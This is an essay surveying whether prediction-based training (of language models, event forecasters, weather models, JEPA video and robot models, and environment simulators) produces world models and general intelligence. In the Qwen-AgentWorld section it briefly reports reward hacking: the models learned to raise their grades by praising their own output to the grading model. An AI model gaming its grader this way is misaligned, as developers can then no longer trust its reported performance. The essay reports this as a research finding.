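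But the researchers chose the weight of 0.1. Over 256 digits, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as would a mixture that gave the counting method a smaller weight. The models were also fairly small, and strings of digits are not much like the text they learned from. The experiment is good evidence that training on next-word prediction does not implement Solomonoff's method. It is much weaker evidence about whether training finds useful partial descriptions, and Zenil and colleagues accept that language models may learn some of the rules behind their data.

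The case for partial descriptions rests mainly on what researchers have found inside networks. Sutskever cites the Amazon-review network mentioned earlier, which has a single unit for sentiment. He credits much of this work to OpenAI researcher Alec Radford and says it led to GPT-1, the company's first large text predictor. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites similar findings, including some from networks trained on board-game moves. It argues that words are only a language model's interface and that the world model is in its internal activity.

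Training may not reward a network much for solving the detective novel, though. If there are eight equally likely suspects, the loss on the criminal's name is 3 bits. A reader who had followed the clues and was 90% sure of the right answer would avoid almost all of that loss. But a novel may have 100,000 words, so a network that couldn't identify the criminal would get nearly the same average score. It could also guess from the conventions of the genre, such as by choosing the least suspicious character. Proponents can answer that networks learn grammar and common phrases first because these reduce the loss most. Once a network has learned these, it can only improve by learning harder things, such as what the characters know and want. Across millions of books and conversations, these small improvements add up. This seems plausible, but it implies that deep understanding will come late and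 need enormous amounts of data.

### From a world model to general ability

A system with an accurate model of its environment can in principle use that model to plan toward any goal there. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves roughly the converse, that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned such a model.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of what happens next never change. The agent always sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness. It is given a goal, which is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often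 as the best possible agent. In the theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of the effects of the agent's own actions, given as P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

An experimenter can extract these probabilities from the agent's choices without looking inside it. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a gate 30% of the time. The experimenter asks it to pull the lever ten times and aim for either at most r openings or more than r. The robot must first commit to one of these goals by turning left or right. There is a 38% chance of at most 2 openings and a 65% chance of at most 3, so an ideal robot chooses "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and switches to "at most r" at 3. The experimenter can calculate from this switch that the gate opens between about 26% and 36% of the time. Longer tasks narrow the range, and the experimenter can repeat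 the procedure for every state and action.

If p is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent and p = 0.5, the error bound is 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.01 at a depth of 5,001, so reducing the bound to a tenth takes goals about a hundred times as deep. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one can still contain an accurate model, but it must pursue goals about twice as deep to guarantee the same bound. The bound is less informative about rare events, since an error of 0.01 is small relative to a probability of 0.5 but ten times as large as a probability of 0.001.

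Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. It also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

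Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a world model. Their proof requires the agent to be good at only a small set of simple goals, so training on a few well-chosen tasks might in principle produce a model that supports many others, though only in the same environment. This is the most encouraging part of the result for anyone who hopes that narrow training will lead to general ability.

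The theorem does not cover a passive forecaster. A program that gives probabilities for next year's bread prices takes no actions and never chooses between plans for reaching a sequence of subgoals, so there are no choices from which to extract a model. Richens and colleagues proved that the result fails even for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Such an agent can choose perfectly by knowing which action is most likely to work, so its behavior does not reveal the actual probabilities. A forecaster does state probabilities, but only of what will happen, and the theorem does not imply that it knows what its own or anyone else's actions would change.

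### The growth of language models

The main evidence that broad prediction can lead to general ability is that programs trained to continue a text have gained abilities that hardly anyone would have expected in 2016. OpenAI followed its Amazon-review network with GPT-1 and several larger versions, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. Sutskever said then that GPT-4's more accurate prediction of the next word was perhaps its most important improvement over the model behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 could also do long mathematical derivations and explain why a picture was funny. By 2026, according to Zenil and colleagues, such models could propose, on an enormous scale, computer code, mathematical proofs and designs for experiments.

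Sutskever also said that networks trained only on text had learned that red is more like orange than like blue. Information about the visible world leaks into text slowly, he said, but a network trained on trillions of words can learn a lot of it.

Critics object that a system that learns to predict people can at most match them. Sutskever disputed this in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a good enough model of people could predict what someone with great insight and ability would do, even if no such person existed, by extrapolating from the behavior of ordinary people.

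Next-word prediction was never the only training, however. Sutskever told Huang that a network trained only on prediction continues a text as a random page on the internet might, and that making a truthful and helpful assistant takes a second stage of training. He thought this stage taught the model how to behave and did not add new knowledge. The later stages have since grown a great deal. Zenil and colleagues also say that the leading systems of 2026 combine language models with methods that build and test explicit programs, and so are no longer purely statistical predictors. It is therefore hard to say how much of their ability comes from prediction. The history shows that broad prediction was an extremely good starting point, but not that it would have been enough. The training data was also broad from the beginning, so this is not a case of a narrow system becoming general.

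Sutskever had become more cautious by November 2025, when he said in a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes. He added that the data for this kind of training was clearly finite. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took his comments to undermine the case that larger language models will lead to general intelligence. Sutskever doubted how much more the same training recipe could achieve, but he did not withdraw the claim that predicting text teaches a model about the world. He still described the training data as the whole world, projected by people onto text.

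### Event forecasting as a general training goal

Forecasting offers a supply of data that never runs out, because new outcomes arrive every day. The questions can be about elections, medicine, football or the weather. A system cannot score well by recall alone, since it cannot memorize the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. Radinsky had argued earlier that prediction underlies planning and decision-making, but the newer argument is that forecasting is a way to train general models.

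The developers of DeepSeek R1, a successful Chinese model released in January 2025, trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The blogger ivy0, in *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, thinks these were the wrong subjects because they are narrow, short and self-contained, whereas predicting text had been a general form of training. ivy0 expects training on forecasting to restore that generality, giving a model a "better long term world model" and so making it better at advising people on decisions.

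Forecasting gives noisy feedback, since a good forecast can turn out wrong by bad luck. ivy0 replies that text prediction has the same problem. A model sometimes scores badly on an excellent prediction because the writer made a typo, but such accidents average out over many examples if the training steps get smaller over time.

The analogy has limits, because forecasting questions provide far less feedback than text does. The outcome of an event provides 1 bit of information if the forecast was 0.5, and about 0.47 bits on average if it was a calibrated forecast of 0.9, and the outcome may take months to arrive. Text gives feedback on every word, and there are trillions of words. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, also point out that similar events are rare, so luck does not average out as easily as it does for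 common words. They propose collecting far more questions, using economic statistics and news articles as well as prediction markets, where people bet on events. ivy0 recommends asking when something will happen instead of whether it will happen by a certain date, because each outcome then provides more information.

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers mostly train on events that have already happened. This weakens the claim that the model can't memorize the answers. Lee and colleagues note that a language model may have already memorized an event's outcome, which rules out much of the historical record as training material. They suggest using events that the model has memorized poorly, or made-up variations on real events. ivy0 instead used events that happened after the model's release, and gave the model search tools that returned only material published before each question's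 outcome was known.

Lee and colleagues also warn that forecasting rewards are easy to earn without good reasoning. A guess on a yes-or-no question will often be right, while a guess at the answer to a hard mathematics problem almost never will. For many kinds of event, a model can do fairly well by learning the base rate and ignoring the details of the case. They suggest also rewarding correct answers to smaller questions, such as what would have to happen before the event could occur. Without something like this, a model could learn to forecast events in every subject decently from a long list of base rates, which is much less than a model of the world.

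## The view that success at narrow tasks is not a step toward general intelligence

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in the 1960s that treating a narrow program's success as a step toward general intelligence is a mistake, which he named the first step fallacy. He and those who agree with him accept that narrow programs work, but deny that this is a reason to expect general intelligence from more work of the same kind. For example, a program might score well at forecasting events in every subject by using a long list of base rates. On this view, its score would not be a reason to call it a first step toward a system that understands the world.

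### The first step fallacy

Bar-Hillel noticed that AI researchers who got a computer to do something for the first time tended to assume that only technical work remained. He thought the step from nothing to a poor performance was much smaller than the step from a poor performance to a good one. In machine translation, for example, which he knew well, researchers had early success with mechanical dictionaries but then found that grammar and the surrounding words often don't settle which meaning a writer intended.

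The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel was too generous. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that an easy early success counts as a first step toward a goal only if there is reason to believe that more such steps would reach it. Otherwise it may lead in the opposite direction. One of his examples was STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's program for solving algebra word problems. It cut sentences at words such as "times", "of" and "equals", treated the pieces as unknowns, and tried to solve the resulting equations. If that failed, it cut the sentences differently. It read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies".

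Bobrow said that STUDENT handled only a restricted part of English, but he also called it "a first step toward natural language communication with computers". Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, wrote that it understood English. Five years later, Dreyfus could not find a more sophisticated theory of language that had come out of it. STUDENT worked because the pieces of an algebra problem must form equations that can be solved. Ordinary conversation has no such constraint. Pundit also relied on a restricted kind of text, since headlines are short and regular.

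People who hold this view often compare success at narrow tasks to trying to climb to the sky or the moon. Dreyfus wrote in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that climbing a hill does not guarantee reaching the sky. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared AI researchers' claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of AI hype, says that a better ladder won't get you to the moon.

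In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She quotes a comparison of this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke, describes this fallacy as the idea that progress in one domain is ultimately progress toward AI that works in all of them. Her examples of supposed first steps are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

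Mitchell thinks that researchers' choice of words makes the mistake easier to make. In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about programmers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince themselves that it understood anything. Mitchell extends the complaint to the names of tests. Programs had outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension", but programs can pass many such tests by using statistical shortcuts, without having the skill the test is named after. Developers would invite the same error by saying that a forecasting program with a good Brier score on questions about wars understands geopolitics.

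Mitchell also describes a long history of failed predictions. In 1960, for example, Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. These failures are good evidence for Bar-Hillel's claim that researchers underestimate how far they still have to go. They are much weaker evidence for Dreyfus's claim that researchers may be on the wrong path, because people can badly underestimate how long an approach will take even when it eventually works.

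### Dreyfus on background knowledge

Dreyfus needed a separate argument that the path was wrong, and he based it on common sense. Notes from his lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (1998), use a children's story that the AI researcher Eugene Charniak had tried to get a program to understand. Penny and Janet go to a store to buy presents for Jack's birthday. Janet decides to get a kite, but Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". The last kite mentioned is the one Jack already owns, yet any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new one.

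A programmer who added the rule that people don't want two of the same thing would have to make exceptions for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions too, since someone may already have too many marbles. It is also unclear where to store the rule, because it isn't specifically about birthdays, toys or shops.

Besides needing many rules, a program has to judge whether a case is an exception to a rule, and so which facts about the case matter. If it uses another rule to make that judgment, that rule will have exceptions too. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that this regress ends only when a programmer decides what is essential. People avoid it because they don't use rules to judge relevance. A forecaster who hears of a poor harvest thinks of imports and flour subsidies without having to rule out irrelevant facts.

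In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described common sense as know-how, meaning knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases. A child who plays with water every day for years learns how it typically behaves and how to respond, without learning a theory of liquids. If common sense is a skill of this kind, no list of facts, however long, can capture it.

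The brothers also argued that narrow programs could not be combined into a general one. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT wrote programs for "microworlds", such as a tabletop of blocks, and hoped to combine and extend them until they approached the real world. The brothers objected that activities such as business and theater make sense only to people who already share an everyday understanding of human concerns, so combining programs for separate activities could not produce that understanding. The same argument would apply to separate forecasters for prices, elections and epidemics, and it is the most direct challenge to Tomasik's suggestion that broad AI could come from combining narrow parts.

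In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) accepted the Dreyfus brothers' history of AI as roughly correct but complained that it left out his own common-sense program. He had expected that program to be hard when he proposed it in 1958, and so had always thought AI was likely to be a difficult scientific problem. Some researchers, then, were working on common sense without assuming that general intelligence was close.

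Dreyfus's argument is strong against systems made of written rules, but its implications are less clear for neural networks, which learn from many cases, much as the Dreyfuses thought a child does. In 1988 they said that networks deserved a chance, but warned that the common-sense problem might return. A network has to treat new cases as similar to old ones, and cases can be similar in many ways. For example, a number sequence in an intelligence test has more than one possible continuation, but most people agree on which is reasonable. A designer can build in a preference for certain patterns, now usually called an inductive bias, but this gives the network the designer's judgment for only one context. The Dreyfuses thought that a network might have to have human needs, emotions and a humanlike body to share our sense of what is reasonable.

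### Rare cases

Cyc eventually held more than 25 million assertions, but Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis concluded in 2015 that it had comparatively little impact on AI research. Quanta Magazine, which reports their conclusion, attributes such failures partly to rare cases. A database may describe what usually happens when someone orders a meal, but the customer might also leave without paying or start a food fight. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who builds common-sense systems, told the magazine that "coverage is never-ending".

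Rare cases matter because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose 1,000 unusual events, such as a fire at the largest mill or a bakers' strike, could each upset a forecast of bread prices, and each has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year, independently of the others. A forecaster could safely ignore any one of them, but the chance that at least one will happen this year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. About 960 of the 1,000 would not appear in a forty-year record.

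Broader data helps a great deal. In forty years of records from a thousand similar countries, each event would appear about 40 times. But two or more of the events would happen together in about one year in four, and there are almost half a million possible pairs. About 96% of the pairs would be missing even from this larger record. To forecast the effects of a missing pair, a system would have to know enough about each event to work out what the two would do together.

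Neural networks can at least guess about cases that nobody has listed. Choi and her colleagues further trained a language model on a database of everyday causes and effects. Human raters judged 77.5% of the model's new inferences plausible, compared with 86% of the entries people had written. When a journalist typed "Daddy goed to work", the model inferred that Daddy wanted to make money. Marcus replied that it guessed decently but not consistently, and Choi agreed that it relied on surface patterns. The rare-case argument therefore rules out a finished list of cases, but a network could still handle rare cases by combining what it has learned. The argument does mean that good results on common cases are poor evidence that a network can do this.

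### A hurricane model that stayed narrow

Weather forecasting is a good test of whether great accuracy in one field brings knowledge of others. Traditional hurricane models use supercomputers to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, while Google DeepMind's model is a neural network that learns from past weather. According to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026), it was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on records of nearly 5,000 storms. It uses the present state of the atmosphere to predict later states step by step, up to 15 days ahead. In 2026, it produced 1,000 possible futures for each storm, which forecasters could use to estimate probabilities.

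Google DeepMind's AI weather model has produced excellent hurricane forecasts. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, covering 13 Atlantic storms in 2025. The model's five-day forecasts missed the storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US government model. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center found that DeepMind's model beat all the others on both path and strength over the season. Google DeepMind found that, for storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

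In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) adds that DeepMind's model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the official forecast, which blends several models.

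The model is not especially narrow within meteorology. Forecasters used to need coarse global models for a storm's path and detailed local ones for its strength, but this model predicts both. Ferran Alet, who leads DeepMind's cyclone work, said in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the company uses the same model for everyday weather. The model also worked in a rare case in 2025, when it helped forecasters predict about three days ahead that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen very quickly. The rare-case argument may be weaker here because the same physical laws govern ordinary and extreme weather.

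But nothing in these results suggests that the model learned anything outside meteorology. Its inputs and outputs are descriptions of the weather, so nobody can ask it whether a town should evacuate. In the article on KJZZ's site, Michael Brennan, the center's director, says his staff use their expertise to translate a forecast into the hazards people need to know about. To do that, they need to know things that aren't in the atmospheric data, such as which roads flood and who lives in a mobile home.

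The model's 20 terabytes of weather data take up as much space as more than three trillion words of English, at about six bytes a word, so a lack of data did not keep the model narrow. The comparison is rough because neighboring places have similar weather, which makes much of the data repetitive. But it suggests that the variety of the data matters more than its size.

The case is strong evidence against the belief that any sufficiently good predictor will start to become general, but much weaker evidence against Sutskever's argument, which depends on varied data. Atmospheric records contain almost no information about what people want or do, and the developers were trying to forecast weather, not build a general system. The case also doesn't show whether the model has learned how the atmosphere works. Michael Lowry, a hurricane expert quoted in the KJZZ article, said that such models know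 only the current picture of the atmosphere, but he also said that nobody knows why their forecasts are right or wrong, which makes it hard to be confident of his first claim.

### Language models as a counterexample

The best reply to Dreyfus and Mitchell is that language models also began as narrow predictors. In 2019, Marcus gave OpenAI's GPT-2 an unfinished sentence about stacking kindling and logs in a fireplace and dropping in some matches. It continued with "ick" instead of "fire". Two years later, Mitchell listed its successor, GPT-3, alongside Deep Blue and Watson. Later models of the same kind can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation on almost any subject. The monkey comparison would have badly misled anyone who applied it to GPT-3.

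Language models also weaken Dreyfus's argument about background. Machine translation, one of his examples of a stalled field, now works well, although researchers achieved this by training neural networks, not by improving the mechanical dictionary. Networks without bodies or emotions have learned much of people's shared sense of what is reasonable from what people write. How much they have learned is disputed, but at least some of it did not require a humanlike body.

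Defenders of the narrow-task view can answer that developers did more than extend the training that made GPT-2 good at continuing sentences. Developers used varied data from the start, and later trained language models to follow instructions and solve problems with checkable answers. They also gave the models tools, such as search engines and programs that run code.

The point about data is convincing. Predicting the next word is narrow only in its format, since the words can be about anything, while a weather model's inputs and outputs are always about weather. The point about later training and tools is weaker. Developers added these to a text predictor and kept what it had learned, so the predictor, unlike STUDENT, was a step toward the later system.

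The word "step" can mean an early stage of a later system or work that helps researchers build one. OpenAI's Amazon-review network was a step only in the second sense. It did not grow into GPT-4, but its results were part of the reason the company trained new networks on much broader text. Work on weather models could prove useful in the same way, even if no weather model ever becomes general.

### What would refute the view

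Dreyfus's most sweeping claim, that there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress toward AI, is very hard to defend now. But one can still defend the more modest claim that a system's accuracy at one kind of prediction, learned from one kind of data, is by itself no reason to expect ability in other fields. Anyone who calls such a system a first step toward general intelligence needs a further reason, for example that its data reflects many different parts of life.

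An experiment could refute this claim. Researchers would take a network trained only on weather and train it further on unrelated questions, such as who will win elections or whether bread prices will rise. They would compare it with two networks of the same design, one with no earlier training and one first trained on scrambled weather data. The scrambled data is needed because almost any training might teach a network something generic, such as giving more weight to recent values. Suppose the weather network needed only a tenth as many examples as either of the others to reach the same Brier score, and more accurate weather networks needed fewer still. If this happened in many unrelated fields, narrow prediction would have produced something general.

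## The view that world models need a different kind of training

The machine learning researchers Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton agree with Sutskever that an intelligent system needs a model of the world, but they doubt that predicting text will produce a good one. LeCun wants systems to learn mainly from video and other sensory data, while Sutton wants them to learn from the results of their own actions. Other researchers keep the language model but train it on records of how computer environments respond to actions.

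### LeCun's argument from sensory data

In a 2022 paper, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked why people can act well in situations they have never encountered, and suggested that they learn internal models of how the world works, according to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already know how heavy objects move and what happens when they collide.

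In later lectures, LeCun compared the data used to train a large language model with the data a young child takes in through sight. He estimated that the model learns from about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. LeCun concluded that text doesn't contain enough data to produce human-level intelligence.

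One objection is that most of what the eyes send is repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. LeCun replied that a system needs repetition because it learns by predicting some parts of its data from others. That is fair, but it also means that a count of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Children who are blind from birth are a bigger problem for the argument, because they acquire common sense without seeing anything. They do touch things, move around and find out what happens, which may matter more than the amount of data.

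Zidan and colleagues connect LeCun's argument to Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and language have proved easier for machines than the perception and movement that any animal manages. They say that language models also lack a lasting representation of the world's state. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagrees in part. She told Scientific American that a language model "already has a very good world model", although nobody really understands how it works. She thinks language models lack a way to update that world model from a continuous stream of new observations.

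### How the joint-embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun proposes a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an observation. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues (2025) trained a JEPA system on more than a million hours of internet video.

The training program cuts a video clip into small blocks and removes some of them. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into encodings. A second network, the predictor, receives these encodings and the positions of the gaps, and predicts the encodings of the missing blocks. To check the prediction, a copy of the encoder processes the complete clip. Training then reduces the difference

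‖P(E(x), m) − E′(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with gaps, m marks where the gaps are, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is the copy. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, counted only for the missing blocks.

The encoder could reduce this difference to zero by giving every clip the same encoding, but that encoding would be useless. To prevent this, training sets the copy's parameters to a running average of the encoder's earlier ones instead of adjusting the copy directly, so the copy changes slowly.

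A more obvious method is to predict the missing pixels. Assran and colleagues object that this trains a network on details nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA can leave such details out of its encodings and represent only what is predictable, such as the path of a moving ball. The detective novel is an example of a similar problem in text, since the criminal's name has almost no effect on a network's average score. But a JEPA may also leave out something important because it is hard to predict, such as whether a parked car is about to pull out.

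V-JEPA 2 could now fill gaps in videos, but it had no information about what actions would do. The researchers therefore kept the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of its movements. Each action was seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Given the current frame's encoding and an action, the new predictor estimates the next frame's encoding. It can then use that estimate to predict the following frame's encoding, and so on.

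To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. It generates many random sequences of actions, predicts the encoding each would lead to, and measures how far that is from the goal's encoding. It then generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process several times. The robot carries out only the first action of the final plan, takes another picture and plans again.

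In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the robot moved its hand to within 4 centimeters of the target. Picking up an object and putting it elsewhere was harder, and the researchers had to give it photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one.

### RoboJEPA

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled up this design in *RoboJEPA*. They used a newer version of the video encoder and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Their data came from 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot and included 6,692 hours of recorded actions, more than 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2's robot training used. The system plans from a single photograph of the finished task, with no intermediate stages.

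On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. For a model half the size, the rates were 60%, 30% and 21%. Models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often dropped it. Planning with the largest model takes several seconds, so the robot can't react in real time.

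The researchers also found that the prediction error L fell predictably with the amount of computation C used in training:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

Here E is the error that no amount of computation would remove, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger models.

In simulation, abilities appeared in a consistent order. Models learned to move the arm to a chosen position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and to do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. They learned to get around an obstacle after between 10²¹ and 10²². No model could push an object toward a target until about 10²². In that task the arm starts and ends in the same place, so a model can plan well only if it predicts what the arm does to the object.

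Better prediction did not always produce better plans. The first models were trained to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions, and on the obstacle task smaller models often beat larger ones. When the researchers extended this training to ten steps, performance again rose steadily with computation. E also fell, so it is not a fixed limit of the architecture. An accurate forecaster may still plan badly, because small errors that hardly affect a one-step forecast can ruin a long plan.

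RoboJEPA is good evidence that a system can learn the effects of actions without predicting text or pixels, but much weaker evidence that this leads to general intelligence. The largest models were already close to the lowest error their data allowed, and Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to require more varied data. RoboJEPA also takes no text, so people can only ask it how to make a scene match a photograph. It gives one prediction instead of probabilities for several outcomes, which would be a serious weakness in forecasting bread prices or elections. LeCun's 2022 paper proposed stacking predictors so that higher levels would predict further ahead in less detail, but RoboJEPA has only one level.

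### AMI Labs and World Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. He said it would build systems that understand the physical world, have lasting memory, and can reason and plan. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that the company had $1.03 billion in funding. It also reported that papers by LeCun's circle in May 2026 gave a proof supporting JEPA's training target but found that current models were still brittle. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reported that LeCun told a conference in July that he considered large language models a dead end.

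There is little public evidence of how far AMI Labs has got. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a September TechCrunch article, describes AMI Labs as a leading example of secrecy in the field. Outsiders therefore have to judge LeCun's approach mainly by RoboJEPA, which came from the company he left.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, founded World Labs in 2024 to work on the spatial side of the problem. Its program Marble creates three-dimensional scenes from text, images, video or rough layouts. Scientific American describes a generated video in which a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and the love seat then turns into a sofa. A program that keeps a three-dimensional model of the room could avoid such errors. This would help a robot find its way around, but a full world model would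 also need to predict events, such as what the dog will do next.

### Sutton's argument from consequences

Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. For example, a model might learn that ministers who ban wheat exports promise cheaper bread, without learning whether bread then gets cheaper. He also said that such a model gets no correction from the world. In training, the right answer is whatever word somebody wrote, and once in use, the model does not change when something surprising happens.

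The first part of this argument is too strong, because people also write about what happened. Zhu points out that predicting the next word can train several abilities, depending on the text before that word. If a report describes an export ban and then the price of bread, the model practices working out an action's effects when it predicts the price. If the report describes rising prices and then the ban, the model practices choosing an action, or at least guessing what a minister would choose. But Sutton is right that the model learns about these events secondhand. If most writers are wrong about export bans, next-word prediction rewards the model for repeating their mistake.

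His second point is harder to answer. Language models adjust within a conversation when a user tells them about something unexpected, but their parameters don't change. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, quoted in Scientific American, said that the model "does not learn from experience" after release.

Sutton's argument applies less clearly to language models that developers reward for accurate forecasts of real events. Such a model learns from what happened, even if every expert expected something else, so the objection that it learns only what people would say does not apply. But its forecasts normally don't affect what happens, so it never finds out what its own actions would do. It can learn that prices often rise after export bans without trying a ban. It also stops learning when training ends, unless developers keep training it on new outcomes.

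RoboJEPA has some of the same limitations. It learned from recordings of robots controlled by people or other programs. When one of its plans fails, it takes a new picture and plans again, but its parameters stay the same. DreamerV3, an agent that Scientific American also describes, is closer to what Sutton wants. It learns a world model from its own attempts at a task and improves by practicing inside that model.

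### Language models that predict how environments respond

A language model can also learn directly from records of actions and their results. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained to imitate computer environments. Each model reads the history of an interaction and an agent's next action, then writes what the environment would return. For example, if the agent enters a command in a terminal, the model predicts the text that will appear on the screen.

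The models cover seven kinds of environment: terminals, software projects, web search, outside tools connected through a standard called MCP, Android phones, web browsers and desktop operating systems. For phones, browsers and desktops, they receive a text description of the screen instead of an image.

Training had three stages and drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The developers first trained existing language models to predict how environments respond, adding specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. They then taught the models to reason in words before predicting, using about 7,000 examples. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with nine tenths of the reward coming from another language model that graded the predictions and the rest from programs that checked for exact answers. The models sometimes learned to get higher grades by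 praising their own output, and the exact checks helped limit this.

The team tested the models on 2,170 predictions, comparing each with what the real environment had returned. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 before this training and slightly above GPT-5.4's 58.3. It scored 68.5 on software projects but only 37.8 on web search. This difference is important for forecasting because predicting search results requires facts about a changing world, whereas a computer usually does the same thing when it receives the same command in the same state. Across all the environments, factual accuracy was the weakest part of the predictions.

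One experiment comes close to testing whether narrow prediction can produce broader ability. Zuo and colleagues took a language model with no earlier training in imitating environments and gave it reinforcement learning only on terminals. Its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on terminals, from 52.0 to 63.5 on software projects, from 20.2 to 32.0 on web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 on outside tools. The researchers conclude that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions. But the gains on the other environments appeared within the first ten training steps, which suggests that the model may mostly have learned how to use knowledge it already had. It was also broadly trained from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that a predictor trained only on terminals would become general.

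The team then tested whether learning to predict environments makes a model better at acting in them. They used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on single predictions, without any tool use, and tested it as an agent with no further training. The table shows its scores, where higher is better. The last three tests involve kinds of tasks that were not in the prediction training.

| Test | Before | After |
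|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling outside functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

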